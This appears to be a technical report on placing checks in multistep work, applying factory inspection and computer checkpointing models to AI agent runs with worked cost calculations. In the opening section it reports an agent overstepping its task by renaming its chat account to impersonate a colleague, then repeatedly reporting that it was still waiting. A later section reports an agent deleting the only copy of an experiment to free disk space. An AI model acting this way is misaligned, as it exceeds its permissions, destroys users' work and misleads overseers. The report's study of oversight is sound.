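# Where to place checks in a sequence of steps: inspection models from factories and computing, applied to AI agent runs

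## The question and the quantities that decide it

When work proceeds in steps, someone has to decide when to check it. Later steps build on earlier ones, so a metal part with a hidden crack still gets machined, painted and packaged, and a wrong figure at the start of a calculation affects everything after it. Checking after every step catches a mistake while little depends on it, but each check takes time or money and most find nothing. A single check at the end takes little of either, but if it fails, someone may have to redo the whole job.

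Researchers in two older fields have studied this problem. Operations researchers have worked out since the 1960s where to station inspectors on a production line. Engineers in fault-tolerant computing study how often a long computation should save and verify its state. People who build agents on language models have begun to borrow from both fields, because their agents also work through long chains of dependent steps, and checking a step can take about as much work as doing it.

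### An agent run

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. It becomes an agent when a second program, the harness, runs it in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a command or a message. The harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's next input. This repeats until the model signals that the task is finished or the budget runs out. One attempt at one task is an agent run. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, count a step as one thought, one action and the observation that comes back. The 2,518 runs they studied averaged 28 steps for repairing software, 33 for work at a computer terminal and 10 for analysing biological data, and the longest run had 200 steps.

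A run can go wrong without anyone noticing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name. A check on the renaming, which lay outside the task, could have stopped the failure at that point, while a check on the final result would have found it 81 turns later.

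Early errors of this sort seem to be common. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs, 88 of them from one public collection. In those 88, the error entered at a median of 0.18 of the run's length, and the median gap between error and symptom was 0.67 of the run. In a twenty-step run, that would put the error at about step 4, with some thirteen steps built on it before the symptom appeared. A language model labelled the errors, and in 59% of the 88 runs its choice fell within one step of the one that people had marked as decisive. The paper gives no figure for agreement between human annotators. Rahman and colleagues, who did use human annotators, found that 84.1% of failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct on its own. A silent error is one that gives no sign until somebody runs a check, and these errors are why the placement of checks matters.

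### What can serve as a check

In this report, a check is any test of the work done so far that returns accept or reject. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes code-based, model-based and human graders. The guide is about scoring agents during development, but the same categories work equally well for checks in the middle of a run.

A program can run a test or apply a rule, for example to check whether code passes its tests, or whether a flight reservation exists in the database when the agent has written that it booked one. Such checks are fast and repeatable, use little compute and may need no model calls, but they tend to reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. *VReAct* (2026) reports that, in a small pilot on short tasks, a few such rules changed an agent's behaviour mainly by making it stop for a stated reason, and only secondarily by making it more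 accurate.

A second model, or the same model in a fresh call, can read the work and judge it. This suits open-ended work such as a report, where no program can decide what is right, but the verdict may vary from one call to the next. The cost also varies widely. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra yes-or-no questions about single arithmetic steps, and each check cost 0.874 times as much as a working call. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured verification methods that sample several answers or have models debate one another, and found that one verifier on one output could multiply that output's cost by up to 53.2 and its delay by up to 28.9.

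Other checks are still calibrated against human judgment, which is slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. They also cite an experiment in which 36 participants overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks that could not have exposed those defects.

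### The quantities, and an invented run

Where checks belong depends on a handful of numbers. The table lists them with their values in the twenty-step run, an invented example that later sections reuse to apply different models to the same case.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the twenty-step run |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps (n) | Length of the process; each step costs 1 | 20 |
| Per-step error rate (e) | Probability that a step goes wrong, given that all earlier steps were right | 3% |
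| Detection probability (d) | Probability that a check rejects work that contains an error | 100% for a perfect check, 80% for a fallible one |
| False-reject rate (a) | Probability that a check rejects work that is correct | 0% for a perfect check, 5% for a fallible one |
| Check cost (c) | Cost of one check, in steps of ordinary work | 1 |
| Interval (k) | Number of steps between two successive checks; those steps form a segment | Varies |
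| Cost of redoing | Work to repeat after a rejection | The rejected segment and its check |
| Loss (L) | Cost of delivering wrong work, in steps of ordinary work | Varies |

The invented values for e and c are fairly close to some measured ones. Rahman and colleagues found that the step after a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software work and 5.3% in terminal work. These rates match e only loosely, because e is the error rate when every earlier step was right, not just the previous one. Zhao and colleagues measured a step error rate of 4.9% on their arithmetic tasks.

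The fallible check, with d = 80% and a = 5%, is a more generous assumption. A judge that rejects freely will score well on detection (d) and badly on false rejection (a), so both values must come from the same check. When Rahman and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 whether whole software runs contained an error, it flagged 82% of those that did. But their counts (306 failed runs, 294 correct ones, and 60.9% of the flags justified) imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly flagged only about 17% of the correct runs, but it caught just 32% of the failures. Both models have had successors since, and judging a whole run is harder than judging a short segment, but the assumed check is clearly better than either of these judges was.

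### How errors compound

If each step goes right with probability 1 − e, given that everything before it went right, then the chance that all n steps go right is

(1 − e)^n.

With e = 3%, the chance of no errors is 97% after one step, 94% after two, 86% after five, 74% after ten and 54% (0.97^20) after twenty. It drops below one half at the twenty-third step. An agent with a 1% error rate would get through all twenty steps without an error 82% of the time.

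The formula assumes that e is the same at every step, and a later section examines that assumption for machines and for agents. Its result is the chance of success only if no mistake is ever repaired. When mistakes go unrepaired, the formula predicts success well. Zhao and colleagues used chains of sixteen calculations in which a wrong intermediate number carried through to the end. The formula predicted that 44.8% of chains would succeed, and 51 of 100 did.

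Results differ on looser tasks. Software agents in the study by Rahman and colleagues still solved the task in 72% of the runs where they had made a mistake, because failing tests and error messages exposed it (the study's recovery figures are directional only). *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) reports a larger discrepancy. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of single segments attempted alone, so chains of twenty should have succeeded about 35% of the time, but 72.7% did. Part of the gap came from the grading, which covered the final subtask and only some of the earlier ones. The rest probably arose because a model that can handle the early segments in a given setting tends to handle the later ones, so failures cluster in some chains. Estimating e from isolated segments therefore overstates it, because e counts only steps that follow earlier successes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding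 "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law", and 54% is best read as a baseline for an agent that never recovers.

### Too many checks, or too few

Suppose the check in the twenty-step run is perfect and the agent redoes any rejected segment until it passes. Without checks, the run takes 20 steps and delivers wrong work 46% of the time.

- With a check after every step, each attempt at a step costs 2 and passes 97% of the time, which comes to 2 / 0.97 = 2.06 per step and about 41 for the run.
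- With one check at the end, each attempt costs 21 and passes 54% of the time, so the agent needs 1.84 attempts on average, at a total cost of about 39.
- With a check after every fifth step, a segment costs 6 per attempt and passes 86% of the time, and the four segments together cost about 28.

All of these deliver correct results, but checking every few steps takes by far the least work. Checking every step doubles the work, and 97 of every 100 checks accept the step. If the only check is at the end, an agent that makes a mistake at step 4 builds sixteen more steps on it and then has to discard them all. A later section derives a formula from fault-tolerant computing for the best interval between checks.

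In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent proposed five candidate actions at each step and a verifier chose among them. The share of tasks solved rose from 75.5% to 76.0%, and the total cost rose to 2.32 times the baseline, even though the runs got shorter. These results are only a rough guide to the cost of constant checking, because the verifier chose among candidates rather than accepting or rejecting finished work.

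Whether to check at all depends on the size of the loss, L. Perfect checks at every fifth step add about 8 steps of work to the twenty-step run and remove a 46% chance of losing L, so they are worthwhile once L exceeds roughly 17 steps of work. Skipping them may be better for a rough draft that its reader will correct anyway. L is far larger for a payment or a medical record, so there is a very strong case for checking.

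Fallible checks also accept some wrong results. Suppose the fallible check is at the end of the twenty-step run. Out of 100 attempts, about 46 contain an error, and the check accepts 9 of those. It also accepts about 52 of the 54 correct attempts and sends the others back unnecessarily. So 9 of the 61 accepted results, or 15%, are wrong. This is the residual error, the probability that accepted work is wrong.

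### What follows a rejection

Rejecting an item is only worthwhile if something useful happens next. Factories often scrap a rejected item, which means they discard it, start another, and lose everything spent on it so far. The equivalent for an agent is to abandon the run and start again from the original request.

Repair fixes the fault in place and keeps the good work around it, which takes the least effort when somebody knows where the fault is. In agent runs, the fault is hard to locate. Of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested as judges, the best found the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs, and the best on terminal runs found it in 32.3%.

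Rollback returns to the last accepted state and redoes the work since then. It needs a saved state and a "reject" verdict but no diagnosis, and one rejection wastes at most one segment and its check. The twenty-step run uses rollback throughout. The remaining option is to stop the run and either report the failure or hand the task to a person. Stopping gives up the work already done but limits the loss, and it makes sense when another attempt would probably fail in the same way.

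Rollback doesn't fully work for agents because some of their actions change things the harness can't restore. In the chat example, returning the agent to an earlier point would have left the account with its false name. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. An agent can sometimes compensate for a mistake with another action, such as refunding a mistaken payment, but it can't compensate for deleting the only copy of something.

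A restored agent may also make the same mistake again. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the point just before the error would have been enough in 35 of their 95 failed runs. In 56, they judged that the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated it. They based these judgements on logs and did not rerun the agents. The arithmetic above for the twenty-step run assumes that every redone step has a fresh 97% chance of going right, but an agent that resumes with the same bad plan does not have that chance.

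## A production line with inspectors who make no mistakes

When a factory scraps a faulty part and starts another, no bad plan carries over from one attempt to the next. This makes the production line the easiest version of the placement problem, and operations researchers started there. *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (Lindsay and Bishop, 1964) considers a line with stages in a fixed order. Each stage adds work to an item and spoils a known share of the items. After any stage the factory may station an inspector, who tests for every defect that could have arisen so far and removes the defective items.

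Inspecting an item costs money, and so does scrapping one. Lindsay and Bishop treated defective items that may still reach customers in two ways. Either the factory has to keep to a set quality level, or it pays a fixed amount for each defective item it ships, which corresponds to the loss L in the twenty-step run. Their inspectors reject every defective item and no good one, so d is 100% and a is 0%. A later section deals with inspectors who make mistakes.

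### Everything or nothing

Lindsay and Bishop varied both where the inspectors stand and what share of the items each of them tests. They showed that the cheapest programme is an extreme point, which means that every possible station tests either all of the items or none. A factory therefore has no reason to test only a third of the items at a station, even if defects are rare there.

This is because, when the rest of the plan is fixed, the items that reach a station look alike and each has the same chance of being defective, so each additional test adds the same cost and the same expected saving. If testing one item is expected to save more than it costs, the same is true of every item; otherwise it is true of none. Plotted against the share of items tested, the total cost is a straight line, so it is lowest at 0% or 100%. The factory can therefore move the stations to 0% or 100% one at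 a time without ever raising the total cost.

In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966), White reached the same result, under certain conditions, for lines that replace defective items with good ones. The conditions matter because the argument fails when the cost is not linear in the number of items tested. *Optimal inspection effort and scheduling for a manufacturing process with repair* (1995) points out that the traditional models ignore the extra load that inspection and repair put on a line. If tested items have to queue, each additional test can delay the rest of the line more than the last one did, and testing only some of the items may be cheapest. The argument also fails if the defect rate is uncertain, since each test then gives information about the items still waiting. In *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (2006),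 Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding use the term dynamic inspection for testing a batch item by item and deciding along the way whether to accept it.

### Placement as a shortest route

When inspectors make no mistakes, only good items leave an inspection station, whatever happened before it. The number of good items that leave doesn't depend on earlier inspections, because inspectors remove only items that were already bad. The cost of everything after the station therefore depends only on the station's position in the line.

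*Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (White, 1969) used this fact to turn the placement of inspectors into a shortest-route problem. The start of the line, each possible station and shipping are points, and an arrow runs from every point to every later one. The length of an arrow is the expected cost of the segment between its two ends. Each inspection plan is a route from start to shipping through the stations in use, and the shortest route is the cheapest plan.

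Let g(i) be the share of started items that are still good after stage i. The cost of a segment that runs from station i to station j, per item started, is

s(i, j) = g(i) × (work in stages i+1 to j, plus one inspection).

The factor g(i) appears because only good items enter the segment. If the last segment ends in shipping without an inspection, L times the chance of a defect in that segment takes the place of the inspection cost. Now let f(j) be the lowest cost of bringing the line as far as an inspection after stage j. Then f(0) = 0, and

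f(j) = min over i < j of [ f(i) + s(i, j) ].

For each possible position i of the previous station, add the lowest cost of getting as far as i to the cost of the segment from i to j. The smallest of these sums is f(j). Calculating f(j) from left to right, and recording which i gave the smallest sum at each point, gives the plan. White also covered the case in which the factory has only a few inspectors. The calculation is the same, except that it keeps a separate f(j) for each number of inspectors used so far.

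A line of twenty stages has over a million possible plans but only 231 arrows. Penn and Raviv (2004), in *Optimizing the Quality Control Station Configuration*, used a method of this kind to find the best stations on lines of 1,000 machines in a fraction of a second. Shetwan, Vitanov and Tjahjono (2011), in *Allocation of quality control stations in multistage manufacturing systems*, instead compared every plan for a line that also had fallible inspectors, and projected that twenty workstations would take 180 hours of computing.

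### Four stages, worked through

An invented production line has four stages, which cost 2, 2, 20 and 2 per item and spoil 2%, 10%, 1% and 2% of the items. Inspecting an item costs 1, and shipping a defective one costs 100. The factory scraps the defective items it finds and gets nothing for them. Of 100 items started, 98 are still good after stage 1, 88.2 after stage 2, 87.3 after stage 3 and 85.6 after stage 4. The table gives the expected cost per item started for four plans. The sum of the parts may differ from the total by 0.01 because of rounding.

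| Stations | Work | Inspection | Shipped defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.00 | 0 | 14.43 | 40.43 |
| After stage 4 only | 26.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 27.00 |
| After every stage | 23.35 | 3.74 | 0 | 27.08 |
| After stages 2 and 4 | 23.40 | 1.88 | 0 | 25.29 |

All four plans yield the same 85.6 good items per 100 started, so their totals are comparable. Without inspection, the factory spends 26 on every item and loses another 100 on each of the 14.4% that are bad when shipped. One inspector at the end costs 1 per item and removes that loss, but the factory still does the expensive third stage on items that the first two stages have already spoiled.

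The recursion finds the best plan in four steps:

- f(1) = 2 + 1 = 3.
- f(2) is the smaller of 5 (no earlier station) and 3 + 0.98 × 3 = 5.94 (a station after stage 1), so f(2) = 5.
- f(3) is the smallest of 25, 25.54 and 5 + 0.882 × 21 = 23.52, so f(3) = 23.52, with the previous station after stage 2.
- f(4) is the smallest of 27, 27.50, 5 + 0.882 × 23 = 25.29 and 26.14, so f(4) = 25.29, again with the previous station after stage 2.

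Shipping without a final inspection costs at least 27.01. The best plan therefore has stations after stages 2 and 4.

The station after stage 2 costs 1 per item. It removes 11.8% of the items, each of which would otherwise have cost another 22 in work and 1 in final inspection, so it saves 0.118 × 23 = 2.71 per item. A station after stage 1 would remove only 2% of the items and save only the work of stage 2 and one inspection on each, or 0.06 per item. Inspecting after every stage therefore wastes almost as much work as the best plan and doubles the cost of inspection.

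These figures illustrate the all-or-nothing result. If the inspector after stage 2 tested half of the items, the total cost would be 26.14, midway between the costs with and without that inspector.

The best plan changes with the inputs. If stage 3 cost 2 instead of 20, the cheapest plan would be a single inspection at the end. If a shipped defect cost less than about 34, the final inspection wouldn't be worth its cost, because only 3% of the items that pass the station after stage 2 go bad later. The even spacing of the stations, after stages 2 and 4, is a coincidence. If the same stages were reordered so that the error-prone one came first, the expensive one second and the other two after them, the best stations would be after the first and last stages, at a total cost of 25.5. Stations after the second and fourth stages would bring the total to 27.5, more than a single inspection at the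 end.

### Longer lines

In *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, an MIT master's thesis that White supervised, Trippi (1968) applied a version of the route calculation to 48 identical stages. Each stage spoiled 2% of the items beyond repair and gave another 5% a repairable defect. The best plan had four inspection stations, after stages 10, 21, 34 and 48, and cost $3,580 per 1,000 items. The gaps between stations grew slightly along the line because earlier inspections had removed items from the batch, leaving fewer on which to waste work.

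Small errors in the number or placement of stations barely changed the total cost. Five stations cost about 30 cents more than the optimal four, and eight cost 2.3% more. Having too few was worse, since two stations cost 5.4% more than the optimum, one cost 27% more, and having no stations cost more than five times as much. When Trippi kept the number of stations fixed and moved them by a stage or two, the cost changed by less than 0.1%.

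The best spacing was no longer even once the stages differed. Trippi raised the cost of work steadily from 15 cents at the first stage to $2.50 at the last and kept everything else the same. The best plan then had 18 stations, five stages apart at the start of the line and two apart at the end. A three-station plan, which had been within about 1% of the best cost on the uniform line, now cost nearly twice as much as the best plan. In a third set of runs, on ten identical stages, he varied the fixed cost of a station. Inspecting after every stage was cheapest up to about $17 per batch, and above that the best plan switched directly to inspecting after every second stage.

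Penn and Raviv also found near-even spacing on lines of 100 machines with equal defect rates. Unlike the older calculations, theirs included the shorter queues that result from early inspection. On a line of four machines, each with a 5% failure rate, one inspection station after the first machine reduced the average number of unfinished items from about 58 to 31.

### Rules of thumb, and a test of them

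The arithmetic for the station after stage 2 applies to any added station. An extra inspection saves money when the share of items spoiled since the last station, times what the factory would spend on each spoiled item before the next station, exceeds the cost of inspecting one item. As a rule of thumb, inspections therefore belong after error-prone operations and before expensive ones.

A third rule is to inspect before any operation that hides defects. Trippi's example is an assembly that inspectors can test easily until it gets its outer casing, and not at all afterwards. On its own, the route calculation might put the inspector after the casing, because it assumes that an inspector can test for everything that went wrong since the last station. Trippi saw that forbidding a station there would not fully solve the problem, since it would also rule out testing for other defects at that point.

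Peters and Williams (1984), in *Location of Quality Inspection Stations*, tested five rules of thumb that had circulated without any empirical test. For each rule, they identified the condition that was supposed to make it work, then ran experiments to see whether the rule did well when that condition held. For a rule like inspecting before expensive operations, the condition would be something like large differences in cost between stages. For several of the five rules, the condition had no association with how well the rule performed. Constraints on the production process also affected the results.

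One likely reason is that the saving is a product of two numbers, and each rule uses only one of them. Suppose the first two stages of the four-stage line each spoiled 1% of the items. A station before the expensive third stage would then save 0.02 × 23 = 0.46 and cost 1, so following the rule would lose money. Shetwan and colleagues describe a 1990 simulation by Saxena and others in which inspection time most influenced the choice of rule. Penn and Raviv doubt that anyone can derive a dependable rule of thumb, because the best positions are very sensitive to figures that differ from station to station. The rules are probably best used to find candidate positions to test with the inequality.

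### How the field grew

Raz surveyed this work in 1986. In 2006, Mandroli and colleagues covered nearly 100 articles from four decades, including a newer branch that places sensors to find the source of defects. That branch exists because inspection as Lindsay and Bishop framed it only filters out bad items, without improving the process that makes them. Perfect inspectors remained the most common assumption, made in 32 of the 58 inspection papers that Mandroli and colleagues sorted by inspector accuracy. Other papers added repeated tests, mixed products, limited budgets and lines that merge, which a later section covers.

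Shetwan and colleagues found that dynamic programming, which includes the recursion above, was still the most common technique, used in 29% of the 62 papers they counted. They also found that most analytical papers covered only three to five workstations, too few for real factories.

Applications to real factories were rare. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, believed theirs was the first paper in the field to report one, 33 years after Lindsay and Bishop. They worked with a Hewlett-Packard plant whose managers vaguely suspected that they were testing too much. The plant's tests were imperfect, and despite collecting a lot of data, Chevalier and Wein couldn't estimate the inputs well enough to calculate the best policy. They applied a simpler one piecemeal, and their limited figures suggest that it easily beat the plant's old policy. Trippi had foreseen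 that a factory wouldn't know its defect rates unless it had kept records of repairs, and that a special study might distort the rates because people work differently when watched.

### Placing checks in an agent run

The recursion also applies to agents that roll back, except that they redo a rejected segment instead of scrapping everything. The cost of a segment is then the combined cost of its work and one check, divided by the chance that the whole segment goes right. On the four-stage line, checks after stages 2 and 4 are still best, at 29.4 per correct result, compared with 30.7 for a check after every stage and 31.6 for a single check at the end.

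The steps in the twenty-step run are all alike, so spacing the checks evenly is sensible, and Trippi's results suggest that being off by a step or two would hardly matter. Real agent steps differ much more. Reading a file takes seconds, while running a long test suite or handing work to several other agents may take more time or compute than all the earlier steps combined. A check belongs just before a step like that if there is a fair chance that the work so far is wrong.

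Steps that are hard to undo need a check for a different reason. They resemble shipping in the middle of the line, because a later check can't recover the loss. Suppose step 12 of the twenty-step run sends an email to a client, and an email based on wrong work does as much damage as losing 100 steps of work. With a single check at the end, the agent has a 28% chance of going wrong before step 12. Perfect checks after every fifth step reduce this to 3%, since only step 11 lies between the check at step 10 and the email. Moving that check to step 11 removes the remaining 3%, which avoids an expected loss of 3 steps, and raises the expected work of the run only from 27.95 to 28.03 steps. The email itself could also be wrong, but a harness can check the proposed text before sending it, whereas a factory can't inspect a hole before drilling it.

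It is harder to say which agent steps are error-prone, because few people have measured error rates by type of step. In the failed runs from the first section, the decisive error typically came in the first fifth of the run, so an early check on the agent's plan could save a lot of work. But this evidence comes only from runs that failed. It may partly reflect that agents have more time to recover from early errors that are easy to notice, so the early errors that remain are harder to correct.

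When an agent replaces its notes with a summary to save space, the summary can hide errors as an outer casing hides a product's parts. A wrong figure may remain in the summary after the source that would have exposed it is gone, so a check is much more useful before the summary than after it.

Trippi's thesis includes a rule, which he credits to Derman, for ordering the tests within a check. The inspector stops at the first failure, so the order affects the cost. Suppose test A costs C₁ and fails an item with probability p₁, and test B costs C₂ and fails it with probability p₂. Running A first costs C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ on average, and running B first costs C₂ + (1 − p₂)C₁. A should go first when C₁/p₁ is smaller than C₂/p₂, and any number of tests can be sorted by repeating this comparison on neighbouring pairs. For an agent, this usually means running a cheap program that often finds faults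 before paying for a second language model to read the work.

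## Saving work on unreliable computers

A computer can do better than a factory that scraps faulty parts, because it can copy a half-finished calculation and return to the copy if something goes wrong. Engineers call this checkpointing, a misleading name because saving a copy doesn't test anything. Returning to a checkpoint also requires a signal that something has gone wrong. Saving copies and detecting errors each add their own overhead.

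### How often to save against crashes

A crash is noticeable without a check, so the only question is how often to save. Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, complained that computer centres set this by rules of thumb without substantial justification, and calculated an interval instead.

Let t be the computing time between saves, S the time one save takes, and M the average time between failures. Saving costs S for every t of work, or S/t per hour. Failures come once every M hours. On average they strike halfway through an interval and destroy t/2 of work, which costs t/(2M) per hour. The total overhead is therefore

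S/t + t/(2M).

The first term falls as t grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

t = √(2 × S × M).

Young's derivation of the same formula is longer. He assumed that a failure is equally likely at any moment, calculated the exact average loss per failure, and dropped the terms that are negligible when a save takes far less time than the gap between failures.

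He applied it to an IBM 360/50 he knew, which ran two jobs at a time on average for 144 hours a week and had 19.5 errors a week, or one failure in just under 15 hours of job time. A save took 15 seconds, so the best interval between saves was about 21 minutes. At that interval, saving and redoing lost work each add 1.2% to the running time. The total overhead would be 5.3% with a save every five minutes and 3.8% with a save every hour. Without saves, a job that needed 24 hours would take about 60 hours on average, because it would have to start again after every failure.

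The formula has stayed in use for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). Large systems now save their state mostly in the background, so a save that takes several minutes stops computing for only a few seconds. Only those seconds count as S. Cutting S from five minutes to five seconds reduces both the best interval and the overhead by a factor of nearly eight.

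Young acknowledged weak points in his formula. He wrote that real failures cluster because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. He also warned that a program that can save only at the end of a step, when steps vary in length, will not save at exactly the best interval. *Dependency-Aware Rollback and Checkpoint-Restart for Distributed Task-Based Runtimes* (2017) considers programs made up of many tasks of different sizes. The time needed for a save then changes during the run, and the paper calls it an open question whether the formula is accurate for such programs.

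### Daly's refinement

Young's approximations become inaccurate when failures come almost as often as saves. Daly (2006) removed several of them in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*. His model allows a computer to fail more than once in the same interval and to fail again while it is restarting. It also doesn't assume that a failure happens halfway through the interval. When failures are frequent, they tend to happen earlier, because the computer often doesn't reach the second half.

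Daly's first, simple version gives the best interval as √(2S(M + R)), where R is the time needed to restart after a failure. The fuller version leaves out R because restarting takes the same time after every failure, however often the computer saves. Restarting therefore makes the run longer without changing the best interval.

Daly's final formula adds two correction terms to Young's:

t = √(2SM) × [1 + ⅓√(S/2M) + ⅑(S/2M)] − S.

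The formula applies when S is less than 2M. Otherwise, the best interval is M. With this formula, the total running time is never more than 0.2% above the true minimum. Daly also tested the plain version, √(2SM) − S, switching to M once a save takes more than half of M. In the worst case, its interval is off by roughly a third, but the run takes less than 5% longer because running time changes little near the best interval.

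Daly compared his model with simulations of a 500-hour calculation in which a save took 5 minutes and a restart took 10. With a failure every 24 hours, the best interval between saves is 117 minutes, and his formula gives a total time of about 550 hours. With a failure every 15 minutes, the best interval is 9 minutes and the total is about 2,500 hours. His simpler formula for the interval is √(2S(M + R)), where S is the save time, M the time between failures and R the restart time. It still gives a reasonable interval with a failure every six hours, but with one every 15 minutes it gives about 16 minutes, nearly twice the best interval.

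### Errors that don't stop the computer

Some faults leave the computer running. For example, two bits in memory may flip, and the calculation continues with a wrong number. Nobody notices until the program uses the corrupted data. By then it may have saved the wrong number too, in which case rolling back to that saved state restores the error.

Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, studied two versions of this problem. In the first, every error is eventually detected, after a random delay. They proved that this delay does not change the best interval between saves, although Lu, Zheng and Chien had earlier concluded that it should lengthen the interval. Like Daly's restart time, the delay adds the same time on average after every error.

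The delay before an error shows does matter when there is room for only a few saved states, because the last good one may be gone by then. In one calculation, a machine had 100,000 components that each failed once a century, so it had an error about every nine hours. It kept its last three saved states and had ten days of work to do, and errors took about 17 minutes to appear on average. When a save took ten minutes, the best interval between saves was about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every good state at some point in the run was about 1 in 2,600. With saves ten times faster, the best interval fell below 35 minutes, and the risk rose to one half because three saved states now covered much less time and an error that was slow to appear could outlast them. To bring the risk down to 1 in 10,000, the machine had to save less often than was otherwise best, which raised the share of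 time it wasted from under 10% to 15%.

This version assumes that somebody can tell when the error happened, and so which saved state is still good, which is unrealistic without a test. In the second version, the computer detects silent errors only when it runs a verification, such as a checksum. The verification corresponds to a perfect check in an agent run. The computer verifies its state just before saving, so the saved state is always good and it needs to keep only one.

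Verification also changes how much work an error destroys. A crash stops the computer on the spot, and the average loss is half an interval. After a silent error the computer keeps working to the end of the interval, runs the verification, and then throws the whole interval away. The loss is t instead of t/2. If a verification costs V, the overhead is

(V + S)/t + t/M,

and the best interval is √((V + S) × M), with no factor of 2. *Checkpointing to minimize completion time for Inter-dependent Parallel Processes on Volunteer Grids* (2016) arrives at a formula without the 2 for ordinary crashes. In its model, a failed process has to wait for the next save before it can restart, so it also loses the whole interval.

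### Saving and verifying at different rates

A computer can verify its work and save it at different rates. Aupy and colleagues studied repeating patterns with several verifications for each save, or several saves for each verification.

If saving is expensive and verifying is cheap, the computer should verify several times between saves. An error then shows up at the next verification, and the computer goes back to the last saved state without first finishing the rest of the pattern. Suppose there are m verifications per save, with t of work before each. An error in the first stretch costs one stretch of work, and an error in the last costs all m, so the average is (m + 1)/2 stretches. The overhead is roughly

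(mV + S)/(mt) + (m + 1)t/(2M).

With the best t for each m, the overhead is smallest at m = √(S/V). If a save takes ten minutes (S), a verification takes 20 seconds (V) and one error occurs a day, verifying only before each save gives an interval of about two hours and an overhead of 16.9%. The rule gives m = 5.5, and five verifications per save, one after every 33 minutes of work, lower the overhead to 13.9%. As verification time shrinks further, the computer catches errors almost as they happen, the loss per error approaches half the time between saves, and Young's formula applies again.

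If verifying takes much longer than saving, the computer should save several times between verifications. When a verification fails, the computer goes back through its saved states, verifying each one until it finds a good one, and resumes from there. The same rough calculation gives √(V/S) saves per verification, where V is the time a verification takes and S the time a save takes. Aupy and colleagues used a fuller model, which includes the extra verifications on the way back. With a verification of 100 seconds and a save of 6, they found it best to verify at every third save, whereas the rough rule gives every fourth. With 300 seconds and 60, it was best to verify at every second save, in line with the rough rule. The gain was small in both cases, because finding the last good state also requires slow verifications.

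Nearly all the evaluated patterns wasted less than two thirds of the machine's time. An older method, which runs every calculation three times and takes a majority vote, always wastes at least two thirds.

*Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, a later chapter by Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, turns these patterns into a general method for supercomputers. *Optimal resilience patterns to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2016) also builds on them, and covers machines that suffer from both crashes and silent errors. Its patterns keep quick copies in memory to recover from silent errors, and include verifications that catch only some of the errors.

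### The cost of an agent run with a perfect check

An agent works in steps, and a check can only go between two of them. Suppose a run of n steps has a check after every k steps. The agent saves its state whenever a check accepts the work, and saving costs nothing. One attempt at a segment costs k + c and passes with probability (1 − e)^k, so the agent needs 1/(1 − e)^k attempts on average. There are n/k segments, and the expected cost of the run is

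T(k) = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − e)^(−k).

To find the best k, divide by n to get the cost per step, which for small e is close to

(1 + c/k) × (1 + ek) = 1 + c/k + ek + ce.

The term c/k is the cost of checking, and ek is the cost of redoing. They are equal, and their sum is smallest, at

k = √(c/e).

This is the silent-error formula with 1/e, the average number of steps between errors, in place of M, and c in place of V + S. Zhao and colleagues derive T(k) for language-model calls and give the exact optimum, ½(√(c² + 4c/β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − e). If the result isn't a whole number, the best interval is one of the two whole numbers next to it.

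In the twenty-step run, e is 3% and c is 1, so the approximate rule gives 5.8 steps between checks and the exact formula gives 5.3. The table splits the expected work into the work needed even if nothing goes wrong and the work of redoing rejected segments.

| Steps between checks (k) | Steps and checks if nothing fails | Expected cost of redoing | Total, T(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 1.2 | 41.2 |
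| 2 | 30 | 1.9 | 31.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 3.2 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 24 | 3.9 | 27.9 |
| 10 | 22 | 7.8 | 29.8 |
| 20 (end only) | 21 | 17.6 | 38.6 |

Checking every fifth step has the lowest cost, but every fourth is almost as good, and every tenth costs only 7% more. Young's formula, with its factor of 2, gives an interval of about eight steps. A run with checks after steps 8, 16 and 20 costs 28.6, so using the wrong formula does little harm here.

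The minimum overhead grows roughly with the square root of c × e. If a check took a quarter as much work, the best interval would be about three steps, and the overhead would fall from 7.9 steps to 3.8.

The approximation is less accurate when the check cost c is large. For c = 10, √(c/e) gives 18 steps and the exact formula gives 14. In a run of only 20 steps, adding a check in the middle to the one at the end barely lowers the total cost, from 55.2 to 54.2.

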